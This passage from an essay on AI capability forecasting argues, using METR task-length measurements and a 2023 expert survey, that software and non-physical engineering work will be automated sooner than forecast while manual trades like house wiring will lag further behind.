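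New results can also make it misleading to subtract one forecast date from another. In May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks of about three hours. The experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling about every seven months, models would reach eight hours in early 2027. Replacing 2030 with 2027 lengthens the gap to 23 years, even though other work has not become harder to automate. Faster progress in software is a reason to move the date for other non-physical work earlier as well.

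Twenty years therefore looks too long for non-physical engineering. The 2050 date is a long-range forecast about digital abilities, and such forecasts have tended to give dates that were too late. It is also the date by which the last occupation on the list reaches the standard, and engineers' work may well reach it many years earlier.

Past forecasting errors suggest that manual work will lag software by longer than forecast. The 2023 survey's forecasts were 2028 for the payment website and 2040 for wiring a new house, a gap of 12 years. The website came about three years early. If the wiring came four years late, roughly the delay that laundry folding had already reached by 2026, the gap would be 19 years, from 2025 to 2044. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2029, it would then take about 15 more years before robots could wire a new house without help, and probably longer before they could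 rewire an occupied old one.
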